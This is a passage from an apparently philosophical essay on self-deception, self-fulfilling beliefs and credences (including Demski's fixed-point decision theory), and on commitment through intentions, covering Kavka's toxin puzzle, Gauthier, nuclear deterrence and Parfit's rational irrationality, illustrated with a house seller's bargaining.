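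To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students who could not read them, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. The correct answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said. The students then saw the same characters in a different order, but this time they guessed the sex of each character before seeing it and classified it once it appeared. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification, but did not learn their scores until the end. There was also a $40 prize for each of the three students with the most accurate classifications in one group, and for each of the three best guessers in the other.

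Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that looks plainly female. Calling it female earns the reward for a correct classification, *c*, but means admitting that the guess was wrong. Now suppose the student always says that the guess was right, and knows that they do this. Calling the character male then gives them no evidence about its sex, so they still give the guess an even chance of being correct. If a correct guess is worth *a*, that even chance feels worth λ*a*/2, and the model predicts that the student will call the character male whenever λ*a*/2 is greater than *c*. If *c* is 2 cents and *a* is 10 cents (including the value of a chance at the prize), this happens when λ is above 0.4.

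In the group with prizes for classifying, students changed their original classification to agree with their guess on 18.3% of trials. They changed it to disagree with their guess on 11.7%, which gives a rough measure of how often they just changed their minds. In the group with prizes for guessing, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%. Calling a character male could not make the earlier guess more accurate, so all a student could gain from these changes was a feeling of success. The changes also made the most biased students' classifications less accurate, with accuracy falling from 66.2% in the first round to 62.8% in the second. Students may have stuck to some guesses only because the answer was fresh in their minds, but that would not explain why they did it more when the prizes depended on guessing.

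The confidence ratings are more informative for anyone who hopes to benefit from self-deception. Moderately biased students, who said they had guessed correctly 63% of the time, became more confident in a classification when it agreed with their guess. The most biased students, who claimed a success rate of 76%, did not. They presumably realised that random guessing should not succeed that often. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer this awareness from these patterns, since they did not measure it directly. Still, the results fit their model, in which people who see through their own statements can keep making them without being convinced.

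### Expecting to fail

If seeing through an attempt at self-deception can spoil it, people who don't want to deceive themselves might protect themselves by expecting any attempt to fail, as Yudkowsky (2009) recommends in *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive*. He was responding to a religious commenter who wrote of choosing "deliberately and consciously" to believe in God, while accepting that the choice had no effect on whether God exists. Yudkowsky wanted to ask how anyone could keep believing something after admitting that the belief had no connection with the truth.

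He conceded that people often recognize they have no reason to think a belief is accurate, yet don't give it up. He advised people to keep telling themselves that deliberate self-deception will not work. Whenever they try it, they will then think "But I know this isn't really true!", and the attempt will be more likely to fail.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be trying to deceive himself into thinking he couldn't comfortably deceive himself. Yudkowsky answered that he had been careful to write only about *deliberate* self-deception. Hanson responded that deliberation comes in degrees, and that being unable to deceive himself in the most deliberate way would hardly limit Yudkowsky in practice. Yudkowsky thought the distinction was still worth making, even if it was blurry, because anyone who wonders whether their self-deception is deliberate has already reached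 the point where it is.

Other readers took Hanson's side. One objected that people who can deceive themselves would have to start by telling themselves, falsely, that they can't. Another replied that this isn't dishonest if saying it makes it true. A third thought that people who were sure they couldn't deceive themselves would stop looking for cases where they had. Many years later, someone agreed that explicit self-deception doesn't work, but thought that people deceive themselves automatically all the time through what they pay attention to. They added that people can choose to be biased even if they can't choose a belief directly, because all thinking relies on simplifying rules and people can decide whether to use a particular one.

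The experiments partly support both men. In the cold-water study, the few students who admitted trying to influence the test were less confident in its result, as Yudkowsky would expect. (Students who were already unconvinced might instead have found it easier to admit that they had cheated.) But most students denied trying, and many of them accepted the good news. They had acted with a purpose without deliberating about it, which is the kind of case Hanson had in mind.

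### What an agent could plan in advance

The house seller's attempt would be fully deliberate, at least at first, so he needs a method that works even if he knows what it is for, or one that gives him time to forget.

Writing arguments is the most promising of the methods that psychologists have tested. In the multi-laboratory study, students who were instructed to argue one side knew that they were leaving out the other, and their opinions changed as much as those of other participants. But they did not know that the researchers were testing whether their opinions would change, and the analysis excluded 411 participants who had worked this out. Someone who writes arguments to change their own mind also knows the purpose of the exercise, so the study's results may not apply to them.

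An agent can also plan which evidence it will come across. A careful reasoner would correct for this. If the mayor talks only to generals, she should expect to hear about threats whether or not war is likely. The plan works only to the extent that she fails to correct for this, or forgets over the years how one-sided her sources have been. The generals might also give her good evidence that war is more likely than she had thought.

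Signalling to oneself is harder to plan, because the signal stops being convincing if one remembers why one sent it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec mention an economic model in which people act on information they know they will forget, and later infer from their actions what they must have known. A forgetful seller could write 250 in his account book, put the bank's letters in the attic and wait a few years before selling. Ordinary forgetting would slowly achieve what Bennett's Credamites do instantly. Mele accepts that such schemes are genuine, though rare, examples of intentional self-deception. The philosopher Robert Audi prefers to call them "self-caused deception".

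Habits are easy to plan because practice works even if one forgets the reason for it, but they may produce a reaction rather than a belief.

These methods are all slow, and none lets an agent choose exactly what it will end up believing. The seller has to sell by the bank's deadline, and his profit depends on how much he believes he owes. If he came to believe he owed 300, he would never sell the house. The mayor is better placed, because the evidence about war is mixed and no single document can settle the question. But the drills and the evenings with generals could raise her credence well above the 0.8 she wanted, and by then she might see no reason to stop.

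## Beliefs that make themselves true

Some facts change with belief, unlike the house seller's mortgage balance, which stays at 200 whatever he believes. The American philosopher William James imagined climbing in the Alps and getting stuck where the only escape was a terrible leap. He had never made such a jump and had no evidence that he could. If he trusted himself, his feet would be steady and he would probably land safely. If he doubted himself, he would hesitate until he was exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James thought it wise in such a case to believe what one wants to be true, because the belief helps to make it true.

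A belief like the climber's is *self-fulfilling*, meaning that holding it makes it true or more likely to be true. This seems to answer Williams's argument that nobody can knowingly hold a belief acquired without regard to its truth. If believing *p* guarantees *p*, a person could choose the belief for its benefits and still expect to be right.

### Dr. Transparent and the number display

James's climber is an imperfect test of this idea because confidence only improves his chances. The philosopher Rik Peels describes a case in which believing something guarantees that it is true. Dr. Transparent, a scientist who can read minds perfectly, promises $10 to any visitor who comes to believe within a minute that they will receive $10, and nothing to anyone who doesn't. The mind-reading isn't essential, since a friend who trusted people's sincere reports of their beliefs could make the same offer.

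Peels points out that Dr. Transparent's visitors do not change their evidence, unlike someone who flips a light switch in order to believe that the light is on. They know throughout that they will get the money if and only if they believe they will. Peels concludes that they can choose to believe either that they will get it or that they won't, even for the sake of the money, and be right.

*Leaps of Knowledge* (Reisner 2013) gives another example. A volunteer named Alice has to predict the number that a flawless mind-reading machine will show on a screen. If she believes the number will be *n*, the machine shows *n*/2 + 1 when *n* is 0 or more, and *n*/2 − 1 when *n* is negative. If she has no belief about the number, it shows 16. Alice knows all this, and the machine starts again whenever she changes her mind.

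Suppose she believes the number will be 100. She can work out that the screen will then show 51, so she changes her prediction to 51, but then the screen will show 26.5. Each revision halves her distance from 2, but she never reaches it this way. If she believed the number would be 2, the screen would show 2. The same is true of −2, but any other prediction would be false.

Alice can't use evidence to decide which of the two to believe, because the number depends on her belief and she has no evidence about what she will believe. Reisner thinks the ability to choose would be useful here even to someone who cared only about truth. He calls the choice a "leap of knowledge", in contrast to a leap of faith, because Alice knows that either belief will be true once she holds it. If the experimenters also offered a prize for believing in −2, she could choose −2 and win the prize, and her belief would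 still be true. Reisner regards whether people have this ability as a question for empirical research.

He also sets two limits on when an agent could use it. First, the belief has to *cause* its own truth. A man who predicts his own behaviour perfectly would be right if he believed he was about to drop an anvil on his foot, but that gives him no reason to believe it. Second, the evidence must not already settle the question. Reisner illustrates this with Robert, who has a rare illness. Patients who believe they will recover always do, while those who expect not to, or have no opinion, never do. Robert had no opinion when his doctor told him this, so he now has strong evidence that he will not recover, and if he believes that he won't, his belief will make itself true.

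Robert could save his life by switching to the other belief, but he would have to override his evidence, and Reisner leaves open whether anyone could do that. A climber who starts out full of doubt faces much the same problem, and arguably so does a visitor who has not yet formed a belief about Dr. Transparent's $10. Peels replies that the evidence only has to support the belief once the visitor holds it, which it would.

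### Being right whatever one answers

Gregory Antill (2018) rejects this reply in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, distinguishing between showing that one would acquire a true belief and showing that the proposition itself is true. Normally, the first requires the second. To show that I would be right to believe that the solar system has eight planets, I have to show that it has eight planets. Dr. Transparent's visitor can show that "I will get $10" and "I won't get $10" would each be true if believed, but nothing could show that both propositions are true. The visitor therefore knows that any answer will be correct without yet having an answer.

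Antill thinks that belief aims at finding out whether a proposition is true. If so, the visitor's evidence supports neither belief. The $10 is no reason to choose one over the other either, because wanting the money has no bearing on whether it will arrive. *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* similarly argues that rational belief involves both forming true beliefs and tracking truths that do not depend on the believer's mind.

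Claudio Cormick and Valeria Edelsztein, in *“Believing at will is possible”−or is it?*, think Antill's reply does not undermine Peels's argument, because Peels needs only a rule that permits either belief on the grounds that it would be true if held, not evidence for both propositions. David Velleman had already defended such a rule, asking why norms designed to lead people to the truth would forbid a belief that would be true.

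Cormick and Edelsztein raise a different problem. Just before choosing, the visitor has no evidence favouring either outcome. The evidence is the same at the moment of choosing, so it is unclear what makes it true that the visitor now believes the money will come. Silently repeating "I will get $10" would not be enough.

This objection assumes that people can believe something only if they think the evidence favours it over the alternative. A dispositionalist could answer that the visitor has changed in other ways, such as by starting to plan how to spend the $10, but that does not explain how the change happened. Antill seems right that reasoning about the evidence could not have produced it, but allows that there may be some other way to arrive at one of the two beliefs. Reisner mentions a randomiser in the mind that picks one, though he finds the idea contrived. It would be less contrived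 in a machine, whose designers could include any tie-breaking rule.

### When a credence matches the chance it produces

The same problem arises for credences. Let *c* be an agent's credence in a proposition *A*, and let *f*(*c*) be the chance that *A* will be true if the agent has that credence. Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, considers an agent who knows the function *f*, knows its own credence and knows when the mind reader will measure it. If the agent's credence is 0.7 and *f*(0.7) is 0.8, the agent knows that the chance is 0.8 while being only 0.7 confident, which is irrational. A credence is *stable* only if it equals the chance that it produces:

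*c* = *f*(*c*).

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of *f*. There may be several, one or none, depending on how the world responds to the agent.

Suppose first that a mind reader prepares three coins, each with a chance of landing heads equal to the agent's credence *c* that the mind reader will pay a prize. The mind reader pays the prize if at least two coins land heads, which has a chance of *f*(*c*) = 3*c*² − 2*c*³. Setting this equal to *c* and rearranging gives *c*(2*c* − 1)(*c* − 1) = 0, so the stable credences are 0, 1/2 and 1.

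Now suppose that the mind reader is contrary and sets the chance of paying at 1 − *c*. The only stable credence is then 1/2, the solution of *c* = 1 − *c*. A third mind reader is certain to pay if the credence is below 1/2 and never pays otherwise, so no credence is stable.

| Agent's credence | Chance with three coins | Chance with the contrary mind reader | Chance with the cruder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
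| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the three coins, if an agent starts with a credence of 0.6 and repeatedly changes it to the resulting chance, it moves to 0.648, then to about 0.716, and on towards 1. If it starts at 0.4, it drifts towards 0. It stays at 1/2 only if it starts exactly there. With the contrary mind reader, an agent that starts at 0.8 and adjusts in the same way jumps to 0.2, back to 0.8, and so on forever. It can reach 1/2 by solving the equation, but not by repeating these adjustments.

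Reaber calls situations like the one with the cruder rule *theoretical dilemmas*, because any credence the agent adopts will be irrational. Some people have suggested to him that the agent should get its credence as close to the chance as it can. Here the closest it can get is a credence of 1/2, which makes the chance 0. Reaber rejects the suggestion because he thinks knowingly having a credence that differs from the chance is no saner when the difference is small.

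A more hopeful reply comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1954 asked whether a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast if the forecast itself would sway voters. Simon pointed out that if *f* is continuous (its graph has no jumps), at least one value must be stable. At a credence of 0 the chance can't be lower than the credence, and at 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. Real mind readers could not distinguish a credence of 0.4999 from one of 0.5, so under the cruder rule the expected chance would fall steeply near 1/2 instead of jumping, and would equal the credence at some point on the way down.

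Reaber thinks such considerations make "a passable case" that people never face these dilemmas, but describes a guessing game that comes close to one and needs no special mind-reading. Someone will ask you later whether your credence in *A* at a certain moment was above 1/2. If you say yes, the chance of *A* will be about 0.1, and if you say no, about 0.9. You intend to answer truthfully. If you settle on a high credence, you can foresee that your answer will make *A* unlikely, and if you settle on a low one, that it will make *A* likely. You have to stay near 1/2 until you know what you will say, and then move to about 0.1 or 0.9. It is not obvious what you would learn in the meantime to justify the change.

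### Picking the most useful stable credence

With the three coins, an agent has to end up at one of three stable credences: 0, 1/2 or 1. Reaber says the standard updating rule is little help in choosing among them, because what the agent should expect to happen depends on how it expects itself to respond to the evidence. Accuracy helps a little more, since it favors 0 and 1 over 1/2. On the measure used earlier for the mayor's credence, which subtracts the squared error from 1, the expected score is 1 for credences of 0 and 1, and 0.75 for 1/2. But 0 and 1 are tied, and Reaber doubts that rationality requires extreme credences anyway.

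Reaber is inclined to think that the norms of belief provide no further guidance, and that a person could rationally just move to one of the stable credences. This is close to Velleman's view, though Reaber admits he has no decisive argument for it.

Reaber uses an example to show what this freedom might be like. The king of Mars makes you his "advisor" on whether to execute prisoners. Each morning you read a prisoner's case history, and the king measures your credence that the prisoner will die. He then arranges for the execution to happen with exactly that chance, so every credence from 0 to 1 is stable. At first you probably could not make your credences match your wishes, but after many days you might come to think of yourself as simply deciding each prisoner's fate. Reaber asks whether that would be accurate, and whether you would also be choosing what to believe, but leaves both questions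 open.

The AI researcher Abram Demski describes a decision theory that lets an agent's wishes settle the matter. Demski, in *FixDT*, credits its name (short for "fixed-point decision theory") and many of its ideas to Scott Garrabrant. An agent in this theory does not start with fixed credences. Its "beliefs" are maps from credences to credences, which describe how likely things would be if the agent had a given set of credences. The agent then has to satisfy two requirements:

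1. The credences it settles on must be stable according to its map.
2. Among the stable options, it must pick the one with the highest expected utility.

If the three-coin prize is worth 10 to the agent, the stable credences of 0, 1/2 and 1 have expected utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The agent therefore becomes certain that it will win, and this belief is correct. If it wanted to avoid the prize, it would become equally certain of losing. Demski's own example is the magical railway platform in Harry Potter, which people can reach only if they believe they can walk through the wall.

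FixDT and Reaber both require a rational credence to be stable. FixDT also lets the agent choose between stable credences by their usefulness, while Reaber thinks the norms of belief probably don't settle that choice. FixDT requires the map to be continuous so that the agent always has a stable option. Demski treats this requirement as a limit on how precisely the agent can know itself, much as Simon's argument relies on limits to measurement. FixDT shows that one could specify an agent that picks credences for their usefulness and never knowingly adopts a false one. This does not refute Antill, who could say that such an agent has bypassed the question of what is true.

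Demski also considers getting rid of separate decisions about what to do. If a robot's motor turned on whenever the robot was confident enough that the motor would turn on, the robot would choose an action by choosing a credence.

The robot would have to learn which things respond to its credences, which is difficult because it observes what happens but not the chances themselves. Suppose there are two stable credences, one good and one bad, and the robot holds the bad one. While it does, the false hypothesis that the good one doesn't exist makes the same predictions as the truth, so nothing the robot observes will count against that hypothesis. Robert has a similar problem, because if he expects to die of his illness, everything will go as he predicted.

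Demski thinks an agent could probably learn the stable credences that attract nearby ones, such as 0 and 1 in the three-coin case, but not those that repel them. The ones it could learn may be terrible. He imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs as accurately as it can. Its forecasts frighten depositors, and each week there are about 5% more runs than it predicted, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The executives tell them to cut every forecast by 10%. If the honest figure was 100, the network would announce 90 and there would be about 95 runs, so the numbers would begin to fall. But the announced figures would no longer be honest forecasts, and viewers who noticed the policy could undo the cut.

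### Giving up one truth to gain ten

The news network shades its forecasts for the sake of its viewers' savings, but in an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, an agent could adopt a false belief for the sake of accuracy itself. Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, whom Greaves calls epistemic imps, are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her is *c*, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − *c*/2 of coming out to play.

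If Emily believes her eyes, *c* is 1, and each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. The best she can do is have a credence of 1/2 about each. If she could somehow become certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten would come out, and she could be certain of that too.

| | Score for the child she sees | Expected score for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes her eyes | 1 | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | 8.5 |
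| Denies what she sees | 0 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |

On this measure, denying the obvious makes her more accurate overall whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse, yet most people would think the denial irrational. Greaves examined several rules for choosing credences by their accuracy and found none that agreed with ordinary judgement in all such cases. She took this to support the view that rational belief, as people usually understand it, is not a matter of doing whatever produces the most accurate beliefs.

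Assessing each credence separately, as Reaber prefers, avoids the trade. The child is there whatever Emily thinks, so the only accurate credence about that child is 1. Requiring credences to be stable gives the same result. But Antill points out that people who treat true belief as a goal would then have to explain why they should pursue it one proposition at a time. Other defenders of accuracy reply that a belief is supposed to fit the world, so Emily gets no credit for making the world easier to describe. A few philosophers are willing to judge beliefs by their results and accept some of these trades.

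The last two replies seem to explain better what is wrong with denying the child. If Emily accepted the trade, she would be rather like the house seller, except that she would want true beliefs instead of money.

### Where useful beliefs and true ones part

Even a belief that helps to make itself true can be more useful when it is too strong. Suppose the climber's chance of making the leap is 0.2 + 0.6*c*, where *c* is his credence that he will make it. His only stable credence is 0.5, because it equals the chance it produces. If he were certain of success, his chance would rise to 0.8, so he would be safer but overconfident. FixDT would require him to settle for 0.5, but if he cared only about survival, he would want to break the theory's first requirement.

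Beliefs that deter an opponent can be worse still. Suppose a rival watches the mayor and is less likely to attack the more she expects war, so that the chance of war is 0.24 − 0.2*c*, where *c* is her credence in war. Her credence of 0.2 is stable. Raising it to 0.8 would cut the chance of war to 0.08, which may be well worth it. But her belief would then be further from the truth than if the rival had ignored it, and the error would grow with the strength of the deterrence.

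The seller has even less choice about what to believe, because believing that he owes 250 changes what the buyer offers but not what he owes. The chance that the balance is 250 is 0 whatever his credence, so his only stable credence is 0. Most false beliefs that would help in bargaining are like this, because they are about debts, costs or dangers that don't depend on what anyone believes. The seller does better to believe "I will refuse any offer below 250", since this is about his own future behaviour and he may be able to make it true.

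## Commitment by intention and disposition

The simplest way for the house seller to make "I will refuse any offer below 250" true would be to decide now to refuse. He could do this without holding a false belief about his mortgage. But he knows that he would do better to accept 210 than to lose the house, so it is hard to see how he could intend to refuse.

### A million dollars for an intention

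The philosopher Gregory Kavka isolated this difficulty in 1983 in a thought experiment called the toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to actually drink it to get the money, which would arrive hours before you were due to drink.

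Kavka wanted to know whether you could form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to, so he ruled out other ways of forming it. As Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, you may not promise someone that you will drink, hire a killer to shoot you if you don't, or get a hypnotist to implant the intention. You also can't be someone who enjoys pain, or who values sticking to decisions for its own sake. Schelling's house buyer would break these rules, because his side bet gives him a new reason to do what he said he would.

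He thought not. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and nothing you do then can change that.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. You know all this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
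5. So you cannot form the intention, and you cannot win the money.

Kavka concluded that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as their evidence limits what they can believe. (Hieronymi's argument about believing at will has a similar structure.)

The intention can be valuable even if the billionaire's test is imperfect. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) assumes a lie detector that catches 80% of lies and recognizes 90% of true statements, and an illness as bad as losing $100,000. Someone who intends to drink, says so and then drinks can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. Someone who lies about intending to drink can expect only $200,000. Wapner points out that a person who wrongly believed that drinking the toxin could affect a payment already made would have a much better chance of winning. That person could intend to drink for what seemed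 a good reason, and so could expect to win more than someone who understood the puzzle.

### Whether drinking could be rational

David Gauthier thinks you would have a good reason to drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he explains why with a story adapted from Hume. Two neighbouring farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and both would do better by harvesting together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, doesn't care about his neighbour, and is a poor liar. Once he has had his neighbour's help, returning it will be work with no benefit to him. The neighbour can see this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone.

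Gauthier concludes that the retiring farmer is wrong about what he has reason to do. If the farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, he should judge a way of making decisions by all its effects, including the assurances it allows him to give sincerely. Gauthier's rule is roughly that people should honour a sincere assurance as long as they still expect to end up better off than if they had never given it. So the farmer should return the help. By the same reasoning, it is rational to drink the toxin, because a million dollars with a day's illness is better than neither, and if drinking would be rational, you can intend tonight to do it.

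Gauthier replies to anyone who finds this mad that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin", and he offers a comparison. Suppose you could win the money by having someone tie you to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars. Making up your mind to drink the toxin would get you the same money without the night on the couch.

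The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because someone tied to a couch has no decision to make in the morning, while the person in the puzzle is free to pour the toxin down the sink.

Edward McClennen reached a conclusion similar to Gauthier's. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes three ways of planning. A *myopic* chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether they will carry it out. A *sophisticated* chooser rules out any plan they expect to abandon. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it because they adopted it, even if another action has become more attractive. A sophisticated chooser gives up on the million dollars, while a resolute one gets it and then drinks the toxin.

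The way people ordinarily make plans gives resolute choice some support. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, describe Michael Bratman's view that a rational person who has formed an intention will not reconsider it unless something unforeseen happens. Nothing unforeseen happens in the toxin puzzle, so on this view the person should drink the toxin. But people normally benefit from sticking to their intentions because it saves them from deliberating twice and lets others rely on them. Neither benefit applies to someone who is alone with the toxin and already has the money.

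Levy objects that the best plan can include an irrational act. You would do even better to form the intention, collect the money and then change your mind. Gauthier replies that nobody can plan to do this, since someone who plans to change their mind does not have the intention. Levy answers that you will still have a choice tomorrow afternoon. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its results with those of the alternative, so he should judge drinking against not drinking in the same way, and drinking brings only a day of pain. Levy also denies that your intention is a promise to yourself that you have to keep, because you made it to get rich and breaking it would hurt nobody.

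Rudy-Hiller discusses an example from Alfred Mele in which a curse makes a man called Ted drink any vial of toxin he comes across. Ted's only choice is whether to drink it intentionally. His intentions last until he finds a good reason to drop them, and he will have no reason to drop this one, since he will drink the toxin anyway. So Ted can form the intention and win the money, even though he has no good reason to drink. This is a counterexample to the fourth step of Kavka's argument. Mele thinks everyone else is unable to form the intention because they are convinced that they will not even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller thinks they are convinced of this because they can't foresee any motive that would lead them to drink.

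Mele also doubts that Ted would be acting rationally when he drank intentionally. If Mele is right, it can be rational to form an intention but not to act on it. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticizes both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of how the two are connected.

Levy seems to be right that drinking the toxin would be irrational. But someone who believed Gauthier's theory could probably win the million dollars even if the theory is false, because they would expect to drink. If so, the commitment would still depend on a false belief, but one about rationality instead of a mortgage or a lie detector.

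### Intentions to do harm

Kavka arrived at the toxin puzzle after studying nuclear deterrence. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The country has to mean it, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race, so the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka draws three conclusions that he calls paradoxes:

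1. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
2. An agent who is both rational and morally good cannot form this intention, although a vengeful one can.
3. It can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt itself.

People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to. Kavka points out that an intention can also have *autonomous effects*, which occur whether or not anyone carries it out. In deterrence, these effects matter most, because the defender never has to retaliate if the threat works.

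Strategists had already suggested that a defender whose threats nobody believed could hand over the decision to a vengeful person or an automatic machine. Kavka adds that the defender could hand it over to a future self with different values. Creating that self would take something like a re-education programme rather than just a determined vow to retaliate, and the defender would have to treat its own character as an object for others to mould. Kavka compares the defender to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college in the hope of picking up the other students' habits.

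One might object that a good person would probably fail at this and would do better to bluff. Kavka replies that the defender can do both, and keep bluffing if the re-education fails. When the stakes are high enough, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. He admits the risk that the defender may succeed and later commit mass murder on purpose.

Kavka briefly mentions that an agent could avoid corrupting itself by changing the facts or its beliefs about them. A leader who came to believe, wrongly, that retaliation would harm only the guilty could intend it with a clear conscience. This would preserve the leader's character, but if deterrence failed, just as many people would die.

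Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, defends the view that a fully rational agent can intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliation would be irrational. Gauthier went further in 1984 and argued that if it was rational to make a deterrent threat, it was also rational to carry it out. By 1994 he had changed his mind, because most threats fail his test for assurances. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help is still better off than if he had never offered to, but someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if they had never made it.

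The house seller's intention is a threat by Gauthier's definition, since refusing 210 would hurt both him and the buyer. If he refuses, he gains nothing. If he had never formed the intention, the buyer would have offered 200, and he would also have gained nothing. Carrying out the threat would leave him no better off than if he had never made it, so he has no reason to carry it out. If he foresees this, he cannot sincerely make the threat.

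Gauthier allows an exception for policies. A firm may lose money each time it retaliates against a competitor that cuts prices, but still do better than if it had no such policy. By Gauthier's standard, a developer with a hundred houses to sell could therefore rationally refuse 210 for one of them, as long as the policy had raised the price of the others by more than the refusals cost. The exception doesn't cover the house seller, who has only one house. According to Kroon, Gauthier still held that it would be irrational to carry out an apocalyptic threat. That seems right even for someone with a policy of making threats, since nobody would be left to benefit from the policy.

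### A drug that makes threats useless

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit uses a case from Schelling to argue that people can have good reason to make themselves irrational. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. *Rational Irrationality* (2005), a blog post about the case, quotes him as then telling the robber, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more.

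The robber can no longer get anything by threatening or hurting him. The man is also in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. Parfit concludes that the man was rational to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational.

Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour is rational after all, because it is useful in convincing the robber that threats won't work. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies by changing the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. None of this helps him. On Gauthier's view these acts would still be rational, because they come from a state that it benefits the man to be in. Parfit finds this very hard to believe,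 and regards the acts as unwelcome side effects of a good decision.

Gauthier also argues that people would be better off if they accepted his theory of rationality, since they could then make sincere promises and threats. Parfit answers that a useful belief can still be false. He mentions Gauthier's own example of a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. If the demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only when someone called Bertie does it in a pink bow tie, the reward would not make the belief true.

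Parfit adds that it would be hard to acquire Gauthier's belief just because it was useful. The house seller had the same problem with the figure of 250. The drug avoids this problem because it works whatever the person taking it thinks about rationality.

### When it pays to be a cooperator

Gauthier's best-known example of a useful disposition is a willingness to cooperate in a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

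In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two types of player. A *straightforward maximizer* chooses whatever is best for them at the time, so they always defect. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people they recognize as other constrained maximizers, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell which type they are but sometimes get it wrong.

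Suppose that players meet at random, and let

- *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population,
- *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate when they meet, and
- *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one wrongly trusts them, and so gets exploited.

In all other meetings, both players defect and get 1/3. Compared with this, a constrained maximizer gains 1/3 from each successful cooperation and loses 1/3 each time someone exploits them. Their expected payoff is

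1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2/3 from each person they exploit, so their expected payoff is

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The constrained maximizer does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Dividing both sides by *rq* and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they have to be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as to be fooled. The fewer of them there are, the higher this ratio has to be.

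| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| 90% | 2.11 |

For example, suppose *r* is 1/2 and *p* is 0.6. If *q* is 0.1, constrained maximizers average about 0.42 and straightforward ones about 0.37. If *q* is 0.3, the averages are about 0.38 and 0.43, so straightforward maximizers do better.

Whether Gauthier's condition holds depends on how hard it is to fake the disposition. If straightforward maximizers could pass for cooperators as often as real cooperators recognize one another, *q* would equal *p* and the ratio would be 1, which is too low for any value of *r*. People could not tell pretended from genuine ignorance in the Battleship and Hangman experiments, and if they are equally bad at judging who will cooperate, the condition fails. But friends and colleagues have much longer to judge each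 other, and they can share what they observe.

The condition also shows only that being a constrained maximizer is beneficial. As Parfit points out, a trustworthy disposition helps people when they are making an agreement but may be purely a disadvantage when they have to keep it. Someone who could lose the disposition just long enough to break a promise in secret would do better still. Gauthier compared permanent dispositions, which excludes this possibility.

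### Belief, preference and disposition

The house seller could therefore try to change what he believes, what he wants or how he is disposed to act. Any of these changes would get him 250 from a buyer who could see it and was willing to pay that much, but they differ in how easy they are for a buyer to see and how easy they are to undo.

| What the seller changes | How a buyer might see it | What might undo it |
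|---|---|---|
| Belief: he thinks that he owes 250 | He says so sincerely, and his budget and plans fit | The bank's statement |
| Preference: he would rather lose the house than sell it cheaply | He has refused good money out of pride before | A slow change of character, or a payment large enough to outweigh his pride |
| Disposition: he refuses low offers automatically, though he knows the balance and wants the money | He has a record of refusing, or the buyer watched him acquire the disposition | The effect wearing off, or the seller overcoming it |

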